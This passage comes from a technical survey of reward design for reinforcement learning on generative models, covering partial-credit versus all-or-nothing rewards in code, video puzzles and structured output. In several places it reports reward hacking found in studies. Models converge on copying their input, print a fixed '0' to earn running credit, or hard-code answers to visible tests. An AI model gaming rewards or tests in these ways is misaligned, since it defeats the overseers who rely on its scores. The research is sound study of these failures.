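Our 20 percent strategy needs a bonus of more than 1.6. Dividing all partial credit by $1 + b$ and leaving success at 1 has the same effect as adding a bonus of $b$, because the two sets of rewards differ only in scale.

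These thresholds apply to average reward, and under GRPO a bonus has less effect than the table suggests. In a group with eight safe outputs and eight ambitious ones, each ambitious output gets an advantage of −1 if none of them succeeds. If one succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation limits its advantage to about 3.9, however large the bonus is. The other seven get slightly negative advantages, so the advantages of the eight ambitious outputs sum to at most about 2.1, compared with −8 in a group without a success. At a success rate of 2.4 percent, 82 percent of these groups have no success, so the average update favours the safe strategy at any bonus. In this example, the ambitious strategy needs a success rate of about 16 percent before the average update can favour it, even with an unlimited bonus.

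The calculation treats the success rate as fixed, but the ambitious strategy could improve with practice. An experiment by Ramasubramanian and colleagues shows how settling early can prevent that improvement. They asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to rewrite slow C++ programs to run faster. An incorrect program earned 0, and a correct one earned its speed-up, so a model that copied its input would earn 1. Before training, 74.4 percent of Qwen's programs were incorrect, 23.5 percent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 percent were correct and faster.

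If we count all the programs in the middle category as copies, about 2.7 percent of genuine rewrites succeeded. Those successful rewrites would have needed an average speed-up of 36 times for rewriting to match the mean reward for copying, so copying probably had the higher expected reward at the start. GRPO and RLOO, a closely related method that compares each output with the average of the others, both converged on copying. More than 98 percent of their programs were correct, and the mean reward settled just below 1. The models' outputs also became much less varied, which left few rewrites to learn from.

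TailRL, which gives more credit to rare high scores, reached a mean reward of 2.92 with the same training budget, although more of its programs were wrong. Copying was therefore not the best policy available, even by average reward. GRPO got stuck on copying because copying had the higher expected reward at the start, and GRPO couldn't get back to the alternative once that had become worthwhile. Changing the objective was not the cause in this case.

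### Which rewards are safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one, could make the true reward fall. They call the two rewards *hackable* if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ has

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

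where $J$ is a policy's average total reward. If no pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders, the rewards are *unhackable*.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, the proxy and the owner's reward are unhackable, meaning that no set of rooms is better than another under the proxy but worse for the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher under the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

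The first proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time is worth 1.5 to the owner but scores 0.5 on the proxy, while a robot that cleans only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Across all policies, including those that act at random, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If two such linear functions increase in different directions, a small change to the policy can raise one and lower the other.

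Generative models act at random, so the result is relevant to partial credit. For a single prompt, if success is the true reward, the only useful unhackable rewards give one score to every failure and one higher score to every solution, which is the all-or-nothing reward on a different scale. This follows more directly from the settling threshold. If one failure scores $s$ and another scores a lower $f$, then when successes are rare enough, a policy that always produces the first failure has a higher mean reward than one that sometimes succeeds and otherwise produces the second.

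The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A video model's noisy states are continuous, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but the settling argument needs only a model that can mix different outputs. The theorem also requires a set of policies with some volume, meaning one that contains every small variation on at least one policy. The result still holds when the set is limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, but not when it is a finite list. Skalse and colleagues prove that, as long as the policies on such a list don't all behave identically, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward.

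This is a very strict standard, as they acknowledge. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one policy to the other. They describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking" and recommend limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation. The KL penalty in VideoRLVR is one such limit.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a designer wants to know. If a proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. With the supervised checkpoint as the base policy, VideoRLVR's FlowFree run wouldn't count as hacking because the success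 rate rose, but a model that started with our 20 percent strategy and ended with the safe one would.

### Deceptive properties

A sub-property can be necessary and sufficient and still lead training the wrong way. In a maze, for example, an agent has reached the goal exactly when its straight-line distance to the goal is zero, so only a solution gets the best score. But suppose a dead end stops two cells from the goal, on the other side of a wall, and the real route starts by leading away from the goal. An agent at the end of the dead end has a high score, and every way out lowers it. A property is *deceptive* when improving it leads away from a solution, as it does here.

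Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, measured how much this matters by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version kept the robots that finished closest to the goal by straight-line distance. A second, *novelty search*, ignored the goal and kept robots that finished far from where earlier ones had. A third selected robots at random. All three used the same settings, and each had 40 runs per maze.

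| Selection | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average robots tested | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Random | 21 | Not reported | 4 |

To reach the goal in the hard maze, the robot must pass through areas with much lower scores. The distance score was no more useful there than random selection, and the robots gathered in the dead ends. A later passage in the paper gives 4 solved runs for the distance score on this maze.

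In one variation, Lehman and Stanley kept the same distance score but rewarded robots for unusual scores instead of good ones. This solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. The distance score therefore contained some useful information, and part of the trouble came from always rewarding better scores.

Novelty search doesn't always work well, though. With two of the outer walls removed, robots could keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 when selecting for closeness. These experiments also evolved a controller for one fixed maze, while GRPO trains one model on thousands of puzzles. A video model may have learned from its supervised examples that routes often lead away from the goal, which should make it less vulnerable to dead ends.

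The obvious fix for a maze is to measure distance along the corridors. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared this with straight-line distance, using each as a potential so that neither could change the best policy. In the lava world, agents learned faster with the corridor distance than with no bonus, whether they could see a 7×7 or a 5×5 area around them. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit. They also cite a drone experiment in which the success rate at the highest speed was 0 percent with straight-line distance and 43.75 percent with shortest-path distance.

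For a drawn maze, the corresponding choice is between scoring the distance from the end of the line to the goal and scoring the fraction of the correct route that the line completes. The second requires a search through the maze, which takes little compute for a program that already has the layout. In Sokoban, it is harder to find a score that never has to drop on the way to a solution. Suppose one of two boxes is on its target but blocks a doorway the other box has to pass through. A video that leaves it there gets half the credit for boxes on targets, while one that clears the doorway and then runs out of frames gets none. A reliable measure of progress would need the number of moves left in the best solution from any position, and computing that means solving the puzzle.

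## Partial credit against all-or-nothing rewards in code, queries and tool calls

When the output is a program, partial credit takes almost no extra computation. Programming problems usually come with tests, each an input and its expected output, and the verifier already has to run them to check whether a program is correct. The share of tests passed is a natural choice for partial credit, but it can overstate progress because a program can pass most of its tests and still be far from a solution, much like the Sokoban video that leaves a box on its target in a doorway.

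### The pass-rate reward

For a problem with $K$ tests, let $s_k(y)$ be 1 if program $y$ passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails. The *pass-rate reward* is

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y)$$

The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if $r(y) = 1$ and 0 otherwise. A program that passes 84 of 100 tests earns 0.84 under the partial-credit reward $r(y)$ and 0 under the all-or-nothing reward. If success means passing every test, both rewards give correct programs the highest score and differ only in how they score incorrect ones.

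In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards with all other settings fixed. They are not the group that built VVR. They trained two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B) and one non-reasoning model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) on 3,521 Python problems from LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench, and tested them on 403 newer problems. Each run made 768 updates with 64 problems per update and 16 programs per problem, or about 786,000 programs. The runs used no KL penalty. They also trained the DeepSeek model with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

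The table gives two measures, averaged over the test problems. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single program passes every test, and *pass@16* is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and method | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
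| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the pass-rate reward gave the DeepSeek model a clear lead early in training, but the lead disappeared by the end. Pass@16 was lower with partial credit in all four comparisons. Each gap is only seven to nine test problems, so chance could explain any one of them. The four comparisons also aren't independent, because they share a test set. Still, the table gives no evidence that partial credit raised the final result.

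The per-problem results are stronger evidence against partial credit, which should help most on problems that the all-or-nothing run never solved. In the main comparison, the pass-rate run solved 45 of the 819 such problems in the training set, while the all-or-nothing run solved 52 problems that the pass-rate run didn't. Both runs solved 2,650 problems at least once and both failed on another 774, so they ended up with nearly the same abilities.

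Li and colleagues also tried two variants on the DeepSeek model. The first gave more weight to harder tests. They estimated each test's difficulty from how often programs by three models, including the DeepSeek model, passed it, then divided each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard thirds. This variant reached 40.4 percent on pass@1 and 55.3 percent on pass@16, about the same as the plain pass rate. The second variant used the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 updates and the all-or-nothing reward for the other 512. It reached 40.6 percent on pass@1 and 57.8 percent on pass@16, about the same as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

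### Why passing more tests may not mean getting closer

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that programs tend to pass either all of a problem's tests or none, which would make the two rewards nearly the same. Among groups whose rewards weren't all equal, 77.5 percent contained at least three different rewards, and 47.2 percent of the programs scored between 0 and 1.

They then checked whether the updates made correct programs more likely. They found 392 problems for which all 16 of an early checkpoint's programs failed, and used a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to write a correct program for each. One small GRPO update from the 16 failures hardly changed the correct program's probability. Some failed programs raised it and others lowered it, so the effects mostly cancelled out. When they added a reworded copy of the correct program to the group, the probability rose noticeably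 under either reward.

This test measures the probability of only one of a problem's many correct programs, written by a different model, so it has the same weakness as scoring a maze against one stored path. Partial credit may have made other correct programs more likely. The comparison with the enlarged groups also isn't quite fair, because Li and colleagues had added to those groups a rewrite of the program whose probability they measured.

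A better argument is that a pass-rate reward can favour the program that is harder to fix. In one problem, a program must compute, for each cell in a grid of numbers, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the cells together and divided by each in turn. It passed 84 percent of the tests, but the numbers grew so large that it ran out of time on the rest. Another took a more promising approach and would be easier to fix, but it had a logical error and passed fewer tests, so its reward was lower.

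To estimate how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare the failed programs with the correct ones. They called a program *helpful* if it was close to the correct one and needed only a small fix, and *harmful* if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow, or relied on tricks that happened to fit the tests. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds. In 116 of those 318 (36.5 percent), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 (57.4 percent), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

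The first figure stayed between 28.8 and 37.4 percent when the judge and its instructions changed. The second depended heavily on the judge. It fell to 23.0 percent when GPT-5.4 replaced DeepSeek-R1 with the same instructions, and the lowest figure was 21.5 percent. "Harmful" is also a strong word for a program that uses a different algorithm, because some of those algorithms could also lead to a correct solution. The pass rate contains information about progress, since in most problems the best helpful program scored at least as high as the best harmful one. But it ranks the two in the wrong order often enough to make the training signal unreliable.

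### VeRPO: too many easy tests

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, blame the equal weighting of the tests. Their method, VeRPO, starts from a general reward in which test $j$ has weight $w_j$. If $\rho_j$ is the share of programs in the group that pass test $j$, the group's mean reward is

$$\bar{r} = \sum_j w_j\,\rho_j$$

Most tests are easy, so easy tests make up most of this sum. A test counts as easy here if over 80 percent of the model's programs pass it. In 53 percent of the problems that Qwen3-8B attempted from TACO, a collection of programming problems, more than 90 percent of the tests were easy. A program can therefore get above the mean by passing a few more easy tests than the others do, while passing one hard test barely changes its reward. Wang and colleagues call this *cardinality bias*, because it comes from the number of easy tests.

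The bias comes from easy tests that some programs still fail, especially when one bug makes a program fail many of them at once. Tests that every program passes don't affect the advantages, so a large group mean isn't a problem in itself.

VeRPO's correction makes similar tests share their weight. It sets

$$w'_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat{N}(\rho_j) + \delta}, \qquad \hat{N}(\rho_j) = \sum_{j'} \exp\left(-\frac{(\rho_j - \rho_{j'})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

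The numerator gives more weight to tests that few programs pass, and the experiments use $\alpha = 2$. The term $\hat{N}(\rho_j)$ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, and $\sigma$ sets how similar the rates must be. The small constant $\delta$ avoids division by very small numbers. If 100 tests have the same pass rate, together they get about as much weight as one test would alone. The weights are computed from the current group, so they change as the policy improves.

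The paper gives an example with 100 easy tests that 95 percent of programs pass and 10 hard tests that 20 percent pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Extra weight for hard tests only | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| VeRPO's weights | 0.14 | 0.41 |

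Giving hard tests more weight isn't enough to put B ahead here, because there are ten times as many easy ones. Dividing by the number of similar tests reverses the order.

B may not deserve to be ahead, though. Suppose a problem asks for −1 when no answer exists, and most programs forget this case. A program that always prints −1 passes only those tests, and VeRPO gives them a high weight because few programs pass them. A test can therefore have a low pass rate even if passing it doesn't take a good algorithm.

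VeRPO also keeps an all-or-nothing reward for passing every test. It subtracts each reward's group mean from that reward and adds the two results, without dividing by the standard deviation.

### How much of VeRPO's gain comes from partial credit?

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems, with 10 samples per problem and an average of 104 tests. In one setting, the model had a single attempt at each problem. In the other, it had up to four and saw the test results after each. The all-or-nothing part of the reward fell by 5 percent with each attempt used.

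With one attempt, VeRPO scored an average of 1.26 points higher across six benchmarks than GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward. With up to four attempts, the average gain was 3.12 points. The largest gain was on problems from the competition site Codeforces, where the success rate rose from 31.6 to 40.4 percent. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 3.5 points on average.

Not all of the Codeforces gain came from partial credit. When Wang and colleagues removed the partial-credit part of VeRPO, the model still solved 34.7 percent. About 3 of the 8.8 points must therefore come from something else, such as the preference for solving problems in fewer attempts, or from variation between runs. Their other ablations on the same benchmark help separate the effects:

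| Partial credit | Used alone | With the all-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7% |
| Pass rate | 29.4% | 35.8% |
| Extra weight for hard tests only | 35.2% | 35.1% |
| VeRPO's weights | 37.6% | 40.4% |

The plain pass rate used alone scored below ordinary GRPO's 31.6 percent. Adding it to the all-or-nothing reward raised the score by only about a point, while adding VeRPO's version raised it by almost six. Gains on the other benchmarks in the ablation were smaller, between 0.9 and 2.4 points.

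According to the paper's text, giving hard tests extra weight also did worse than ordinary GRPO when used alone. It did worse on three of the five benchmarks, but on Codeforces it did better by 3.6 points. So emphasising hard tests may have helped on the hardest problems, even without correcting for the number of easy tests.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often every attempt in a group earned the same reward. This happened in 60 to 70 percent of groups for most of training with the all-or-nothing reward, and usually in under 25 percent with VeRPO. Using the plain pass rate as the reward also greatly reduced the share of such groups, but the final results were worse. Getting a signal from more groups is therefore not enough if that signal favours the wrong programs.

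### Do the two papers conflict?

Li and colleagues found that a reward based on the plain pass rate did no better than an all-or-nothing one. Wang and colleagues found the same on most benchmarks, but the pass-rate reward did worse on Codeforces. VeRPO's positive results come from a different reward, which has weights that change with the policy and always includes an all-or-nothing component.

They do disagree about what reweighting can achieve. Li and colleagues conclude that neither the granularity of the reward nor its weighting of tests limits performance. But they tested only one weighting scheme, and it wouldn't have corrected cardinality bias. It labelled about a third of each problem's tests as hard, unless nearly all programs passed every test or nearly all failed every test. If 90 percent of a problem's tests are easy in VeRPO's sense, most of that "hard" third is easy too, so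 giving it extra weight would do little to help a program that passes the few difficult tests.

The explanations for the pass rate's failure are partly compatible. The slow program in the grid example does well because many tests use inputs small enough for it, and VeRPO would reduce the weight of those tests. But a program that takes the right approach and fails every test because of one bug earns 0 under any weighting.

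The settings also differ, since Li and colleagues report only single-attempt results, and VeRPO's average gain on a single attempt was small. Neither paper reports how much results vary between runs, so a gain of 1.26 points may not be meaningful. Running VeRPO on Li and colleagues' problems with several random seeds would show whether its reweighting raises the limit they found.

### Rewards for running and printing

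A model that rarely passes even one test needs partial credit for something easier. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, reward the stages a program goes through before it can be correct:

| What the program does | Functional reward |
|---|---|
| Has a syntax error | 0 |
| Has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes $k$ of $T$ tests | $0.6 + 0.4 \cdot k/T$ |

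The stages come from an analysis of how programs fail. In tests of three open models, about 60 percent of failed programs printed the wrong output and about 25 percent printed nothing, often because the code computed an answer but didn't print it. The final reward is 0.6 times the functional reward plus 0.4 times a security score, which drops when an automatic checker called Bandit finds risky code.

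Under this scheme, a one-line program that prints "0" without reading the input earns 0.6 on any problem, while a serious attempt that crashes earns only 0.2. The staged reward therefore creates the kind of safe failure that a model may settle into, as described in the previous section.

Sijwali and Saha trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model using PPO and evaluated each version on 20 problems. The supervised model wrote valid syntax for nine of them. Two versions trained with reinforcement learning did so for three and five, and a third, which continued from one of the earlier runs, wrote it for 12. The third was also the only version to pass any tests, which it did on one problem. These numbers are too small to show that partial credit helped, and there was no all-or-nothing run for comparison, as Sijwali and Saha acknowledge.

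The reported rewards also don't match the stages. With valid syntax on 12 of 20 problems and a perfect security score, the average reward would have to be at least 0.47, but the paper gives 0.41. The evaluation may have used a stricter functional score than the one in the table.

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, compared a similar reward with an all-or-nothing one. They trained models to solve competition problems in less common programming languages, normally with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. In two extra runs on Lua, a program that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2.

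| Reward for Qwen3-4B | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems in Lua |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

During training, the partial reward rose faster than the full one. The model's output often contained an answer labeled a "draft", followed by a program that printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem.

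The held-out Codeforces results show fairly clearly that the partial reward did harm. The LiveCodeBench results are less clear, because two other all-or-nothing runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9 and 21.6 percent. The model still learned with the partial reward, since the untrained model scored only 11 percent on LiveCodeBench.

When success is worth 1, a partial reward of 0.2 has a small effect only in groups that also contain a correct program. In a group with no success, GRPO's normalisation removes the difference in scale, so even a small partial reward can do damage. If 16 of 32 programs run and give wrong answers while the other 16 crash, the first 16 get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. These advantages would be the same if the partial reward were 0.02 or 0.9.

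Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw similar exploitation when they gave credit for passing only the tests shown in the prompt, as models learned to write those answers directly into the program. Agentica and Together AI avoided partial rewards when training DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a 2025 coding model, because they were concerned that such rewards could lead to reward hacking, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*. The Decoder reports that the model got a positive reward only if its program passed every test, and that for problems with many tests they used the 15 hardest. They trained the model on 24,000 problems, and it reached 60.6 percent on LiveCodeBench, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. An all-or-nothing reward can therefore produce a strong coding model, but this result doesn't show how the same model would have done with partial credit.

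### Learning Fortran from very few successes

Agnostics also provides an example of an all-or-nothing reward working when success was very rare. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to solve the training problems in Fortran, only 158 of about 172,000 programs were correct, or 0.09 percent. With groups of 32, at most 3 percent could have contained a correct program. The reward was zero for the first several updates.

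The model still learned. Over the training run, 6.6 percent of its programs were correct, and its score on LiveCodeBench problems in Fortran rose from about 0 to 15 percent. By comparison, the all-or-nothing reward in VideoRLVR produced no improvement on FlowFree, even though that model started with a 2.4 percent success rate.

The likely reason is that the model lacked only one part of the skill. Qwen3-4B could already solve 34 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems in Python, and its main difficulty was writing valid Fortran. What it learned from one correct program, such as how to declare a variable or read the input, would help with every other problem. A single correct program in a group of 32 also gets a large advantage, about 5.6.

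Before training a model on Fortran and OCaml, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues showed another language model a set of faulty programs, asked it for advice, and put that advice in the training prompt. This raised the starting success rate just enough for learning to begin. This alternative to partial credit doesn't change what the reward measures, and the trained model no longer needed the advice in testing. But it doesn't always work. Two smaller models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, didn't improve when trained on the same problems, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

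### Structured text, queries and tool calls

Sometimes the form of an output is itself a large part of the task. Software often needs a language model to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields, and one missing bracket can make the reply unreadable. Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, trained Qwen3-4B to write recipes in this format with a weighted sum of five sub-scores:

- whether all the required field names appear;
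- whether the reply marks its data as a JSON block;
- whether a standard program can read the JSON;
- how much the content overlaps with a reference recipe;
- whether the length is within set limits.

The reward gave the most weight to readable JSON and required fields. After 250 updates, 92.1 percent of the outputs were readable, compared with 72.1 percent for the model with only supervised training. The content score rose from 80.0 to 84.5 percent. Readability improved during the first 100 updates, and content improved mostly after that. Similarly, the models in the GDPO experiments learned to keep answers short before they learned to solve hard problems.

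Removing one sub-score at a time shows that the model learned mainly what the reward measured:

| Reward | Readable JSON | Structural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All sub-scores | 92.1% | 89.7% |
| Without readability | 68.3% | 85.2% |
| Without required fields | 90.5% | 45.6% |
| Without JSON block | 88.2% | 87.1% |

Without the score for required fields, the model wrote readable JSON that often left out fields such as the cooking steps. In the second row, structural accuracy is higher than readability, so structural accuracy must count some outputs that a program can't read. The score for required fields can also credit unreadable outputs, since it checks only that the field names appear somewhere in the text.

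Hu and Wu justify their reward by citing potential-based shaping, but its guarantee doesn't cover sub-scores for a finished output. Their experiments also didn't test an all-or-nothing reward. One for correct form might have worked well too, because the supervised model already wrote readable JSON most of the time. Another option is to block invalid tokens while the model writes. The tool Outlines does this and made every output readable, but generation took about six times as long.

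Hu and Wu suggest that the same approach could work for database queries, with a parser to check the syntax and a second check that the query uses the right tables. These are useful minimum requirements, but a query can meet both and still return the wrong data. Adding credit for resemblance to a stored query has the same drawback as comparing a maze path with a stored route. If the request is for all customers who placed no orders in 2025, a query that copies the stored one but has the year 2024 matches it almost word for word and may return the wrong customers, while a correct query that combines the tables in a different way may share little text with it.

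Running both queries and comparing the results avoids this problem, but whether the results match depends on the test database. If every customer in it ordered something in both years, the correct query and the one with the wrong year both return an empty list. An all-or-nothing reward based on results could then give full marks to the wrong query.

Tool calls, which a model uses to run another program, also need both the right form and the right content. Hu and Wu report a structural accuracy of 91.2 percent on a tool-use task, so most calls had the required structure, but this figure does not measure whether they were the right calls to make. The GDPO experiments graded the reward for correct calls, but they tested how to normalise that reward, not whether grading it was useful.

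### When partial credit helps

Partial credit is usually used because the starting success rate is low. The video results fit this, with a clear gain on FlowFree but not on Maze. The problems in the pass-rate study are closer to Maze, since the model eventually solved about three quarters of the training problems at least once under either reward. But the Fortran result shows that partial credit isn't always necessary when the success rate is low. The need for it may depend on how much the model can learn from one success that helps with other problems. Learning a language's syntax helps with every program, but solving one FlowFree board may not help much with the next.

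What the partial score measures seems to matter more. A correct path on a FlowFree board is usually part of a solution, though it sometimes blocks another path. A passed test is only evidence about how a program behaves, and a program with the wrong algorithm can pass the same test. Printing something is even weaker evidence. This matches the results for code, where credit for running without an error did harm, the plain pass rate made little difference, and the pass rate with VeRPO's weights helped. A designer could test a partial score before training by asking the model to repair a sample of its failed outputs. If outputs with higher scores aren't easier to repair, the score is a poor measure of progress.

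The third difference is whether full success has its own reward. In the VeRPO ablations on Codeforces, adding an all-or-nothing reward to the plain pass rate raised the success rate from 29.4 to 35.8 percent. In the pass-rate study, switching to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training brought pass@16 back to its level under all-or-nothing training. The plain pass rate did not clearly improve on the all-or-nothing reward in either case, so a reward for full success may limit the damage from a poor partial score without making that score useful.

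The reward for full success also has to matter in groups where no program succeeds. Agnostics gave a correct program five times the reward of one that only ran, but that ratio had no effect in groups without a correct program. VeRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small difference in partial credit stays small. When Wang and colleagues restored the division, the result on Codeforces fell from 40.4 to 38.1 percent. Switching to the all-or-nothing reward goes further, because groups without a success then have no effect.

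The best time to switch probably depends on the task. DELTA (Sun et al., 2025) also began with the pass rate and then changed to the all-or-nothing reward. Li and colleagues describe its aim as unlocking new algorithms on synthetic tasks. A warm-up helps more there than on problems the model can often solve already, but it has to last until correct programs start to appear. Otherwise, every group scores zero again after the switch and learning stops.

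## Assigning credit to steps within a generation

VideoRLVR's sub-scores measure separate properties of a finished video, but they don't distinguish between parts of the process that produced it. If one illegal push lowers a Sokoban video's reward below its group's mean, the update also makes the legal moves before and after that push less likely. The verifier has to find the illegal push to count it, but the reward doesn't include its position.

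Training can still work because such errors average out. If other videos of the same puzzle have the same good opening without the illegal push, the opening gets positive advantages in those videos, while the push gets mostly negative ones. But averaging takes many samples, and the model has to generate a video for each one.

Knowing which move was wrong wouldn't be enough to assign credit, because every denoising step works on the whole video and no single step produced the illegal push. For this kind of model, credit has to go to denoising steps. It can go to individual moves or drawing commands only if a model generates them one after another.

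### Training only the early denoising steps

Zhu and colleagues train on only the first half of the denoising steps, a strategy they call *Early-Step Focus*, without measuring what each step contributes. The model still runs all 20 steps to produce each video, which the verifier scores as usual. But the sampler adds random noise only during the first 10 steps, and the update computes probabilities and gradients only for those. All 10 get the same advantage.

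The idea is that early steps settle the layout and later ones fill in the details. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, explain why this happens in image generation. At noise level $t$, which runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (clean), the ratio of signal to noise for a pattern of spatial frequency $k$ is

$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(k) = \left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2 \frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}$$

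A higher $k$ means a finer pattern, and $\alpha$ describes how quickly signal strength falls as patterns get finer. If $\alpha$ is 2, a broad pattern with $k = 1$ is as strong as the noise at $t = 0.5$. A pattern ten times finer doesn't match the noise until $t$ is about 0.09, close to the end.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two ways of training on Maze:

| Denoising steps trained | Success rate | F1 | Time per training step |
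|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 72.3% | 84.6 | 156 s |
| First 10 | 72.2% | 84.4 | 93.5 s |

The difference in success is one maze in 1,000, and training was 40 percent faster. Training time fell by less than half because the model still has to generate the whole video. If each trained step adds the same amount of time, it adds about 6 seconds, and the remaining work takes about 31.

For Maze, then, training the last 10 steps made no measurable difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the early steps carry most of the information about structure. This is plausible, but they didn't try training only the last 10 steps. If that had worked equally well, it would suggest that either half is enough. This could happen because one network performs all 20 steps, so an update computed at one noise level also changes its predictions at the others. Removing the late noise may also have helped, since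 the reward then depends less on randomness unrelated to the early steps.

The comparison also covers only Maze, where the answer is a long line across the picture. Later steps might matter more in Sokoban, because whether a box stops on its target or one cell short is a finer detail.

### Scoring a drawing after each command

A program that draws a picture is made up of separate commands, and a computer can often run it before it is finished. *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation* (Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues, 2026) uses this to assign credit to individual commands. Its method, IR4RL, trains models to write code that reproduces a given image, in either SVG, a vector graphics format, or TikZ, a language for scientific figures.

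After each drawing command, the training system adds any closing syntax the program still needs and renders the picture so far. It then scores the picture's similarity to the target, from −1 to 1. If $F_j$ is the score after command $j$, the reward for that command is the change it made:

$$\Delta_j = F_j - F_{j-1}$$

A blank canvas scores −1. Suppose the target is a red house with a grey roof and a yellow window, and the model writes four commands (the scores are invented):

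| Command | Score after the command | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (blank canvas) | −1.0 | – |
| Red wall | 0.1 | +1.1 |
| Grey roof | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Stray black square | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Yellow window | 0.4 | +0.2 |

The changes add up to 1.4, which is the final score minus the blank canvas's score, $0.4 - (-1)$. Every intermediate score cancels, as in potential-based shaping, but the final score remains. The total therefore ranks finished pictures exactly as the final score does, and a model can't raise it by drawing something wrong and then fixing it. If the final score were the only reward, all four commands would get the same advantage, so training would make the stray square more likely whenever this picture scored above the group's average.

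Some commands help only later. To draw a black ring, for example, a program can draw a black disc and then put a smaller white disc on top. The black disc may make the picture less similar to the target until the white one arrives. IR4RL handles this by passing part of each change back to earlier tokens. If $b_j$ is the position of the last token in command $j$, the token at position $t$ receives

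$$A_t^{\text{process}} = \sum_{j:\, b_j \ge t} \lambda^{\,b_j - t}\, \Delta_j$$

The best results on SVG came with $\lambda = 0.9$. Suppose the first command draws the black disc and lowers the score by 0.2, and the second draws the white disc and raises it by 0.9. If the second command ends 10 tokens after the first, the last token of the first command gets $-0.2 + 0.9^{10} \times 0.9$, or about +0.11. If it ends 20 tokens after, that token gets about −0.09, so the first command is penalised even though it is useful.

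About 15 percent of SVG tokens end a command, so an average command is about seven tokens long, and the credit passed back roughly halves over that distance. The method can therefore reward preparation for the next command or two, but it gives little credit for benefits that come much later. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would pass back the full credit, but this worked less well than 0.9.

Kaduri and colleagues multiply this term by 10 and add the ordinary GRPO advantage for the finished picture. They keep the GRPO advantage because a program can improve the picture with every command and still stop too early, for example after drawing just the wall. The process term isn't compared with the group, so even a mediocre first command gets positive credit for improving on a blank canvas.

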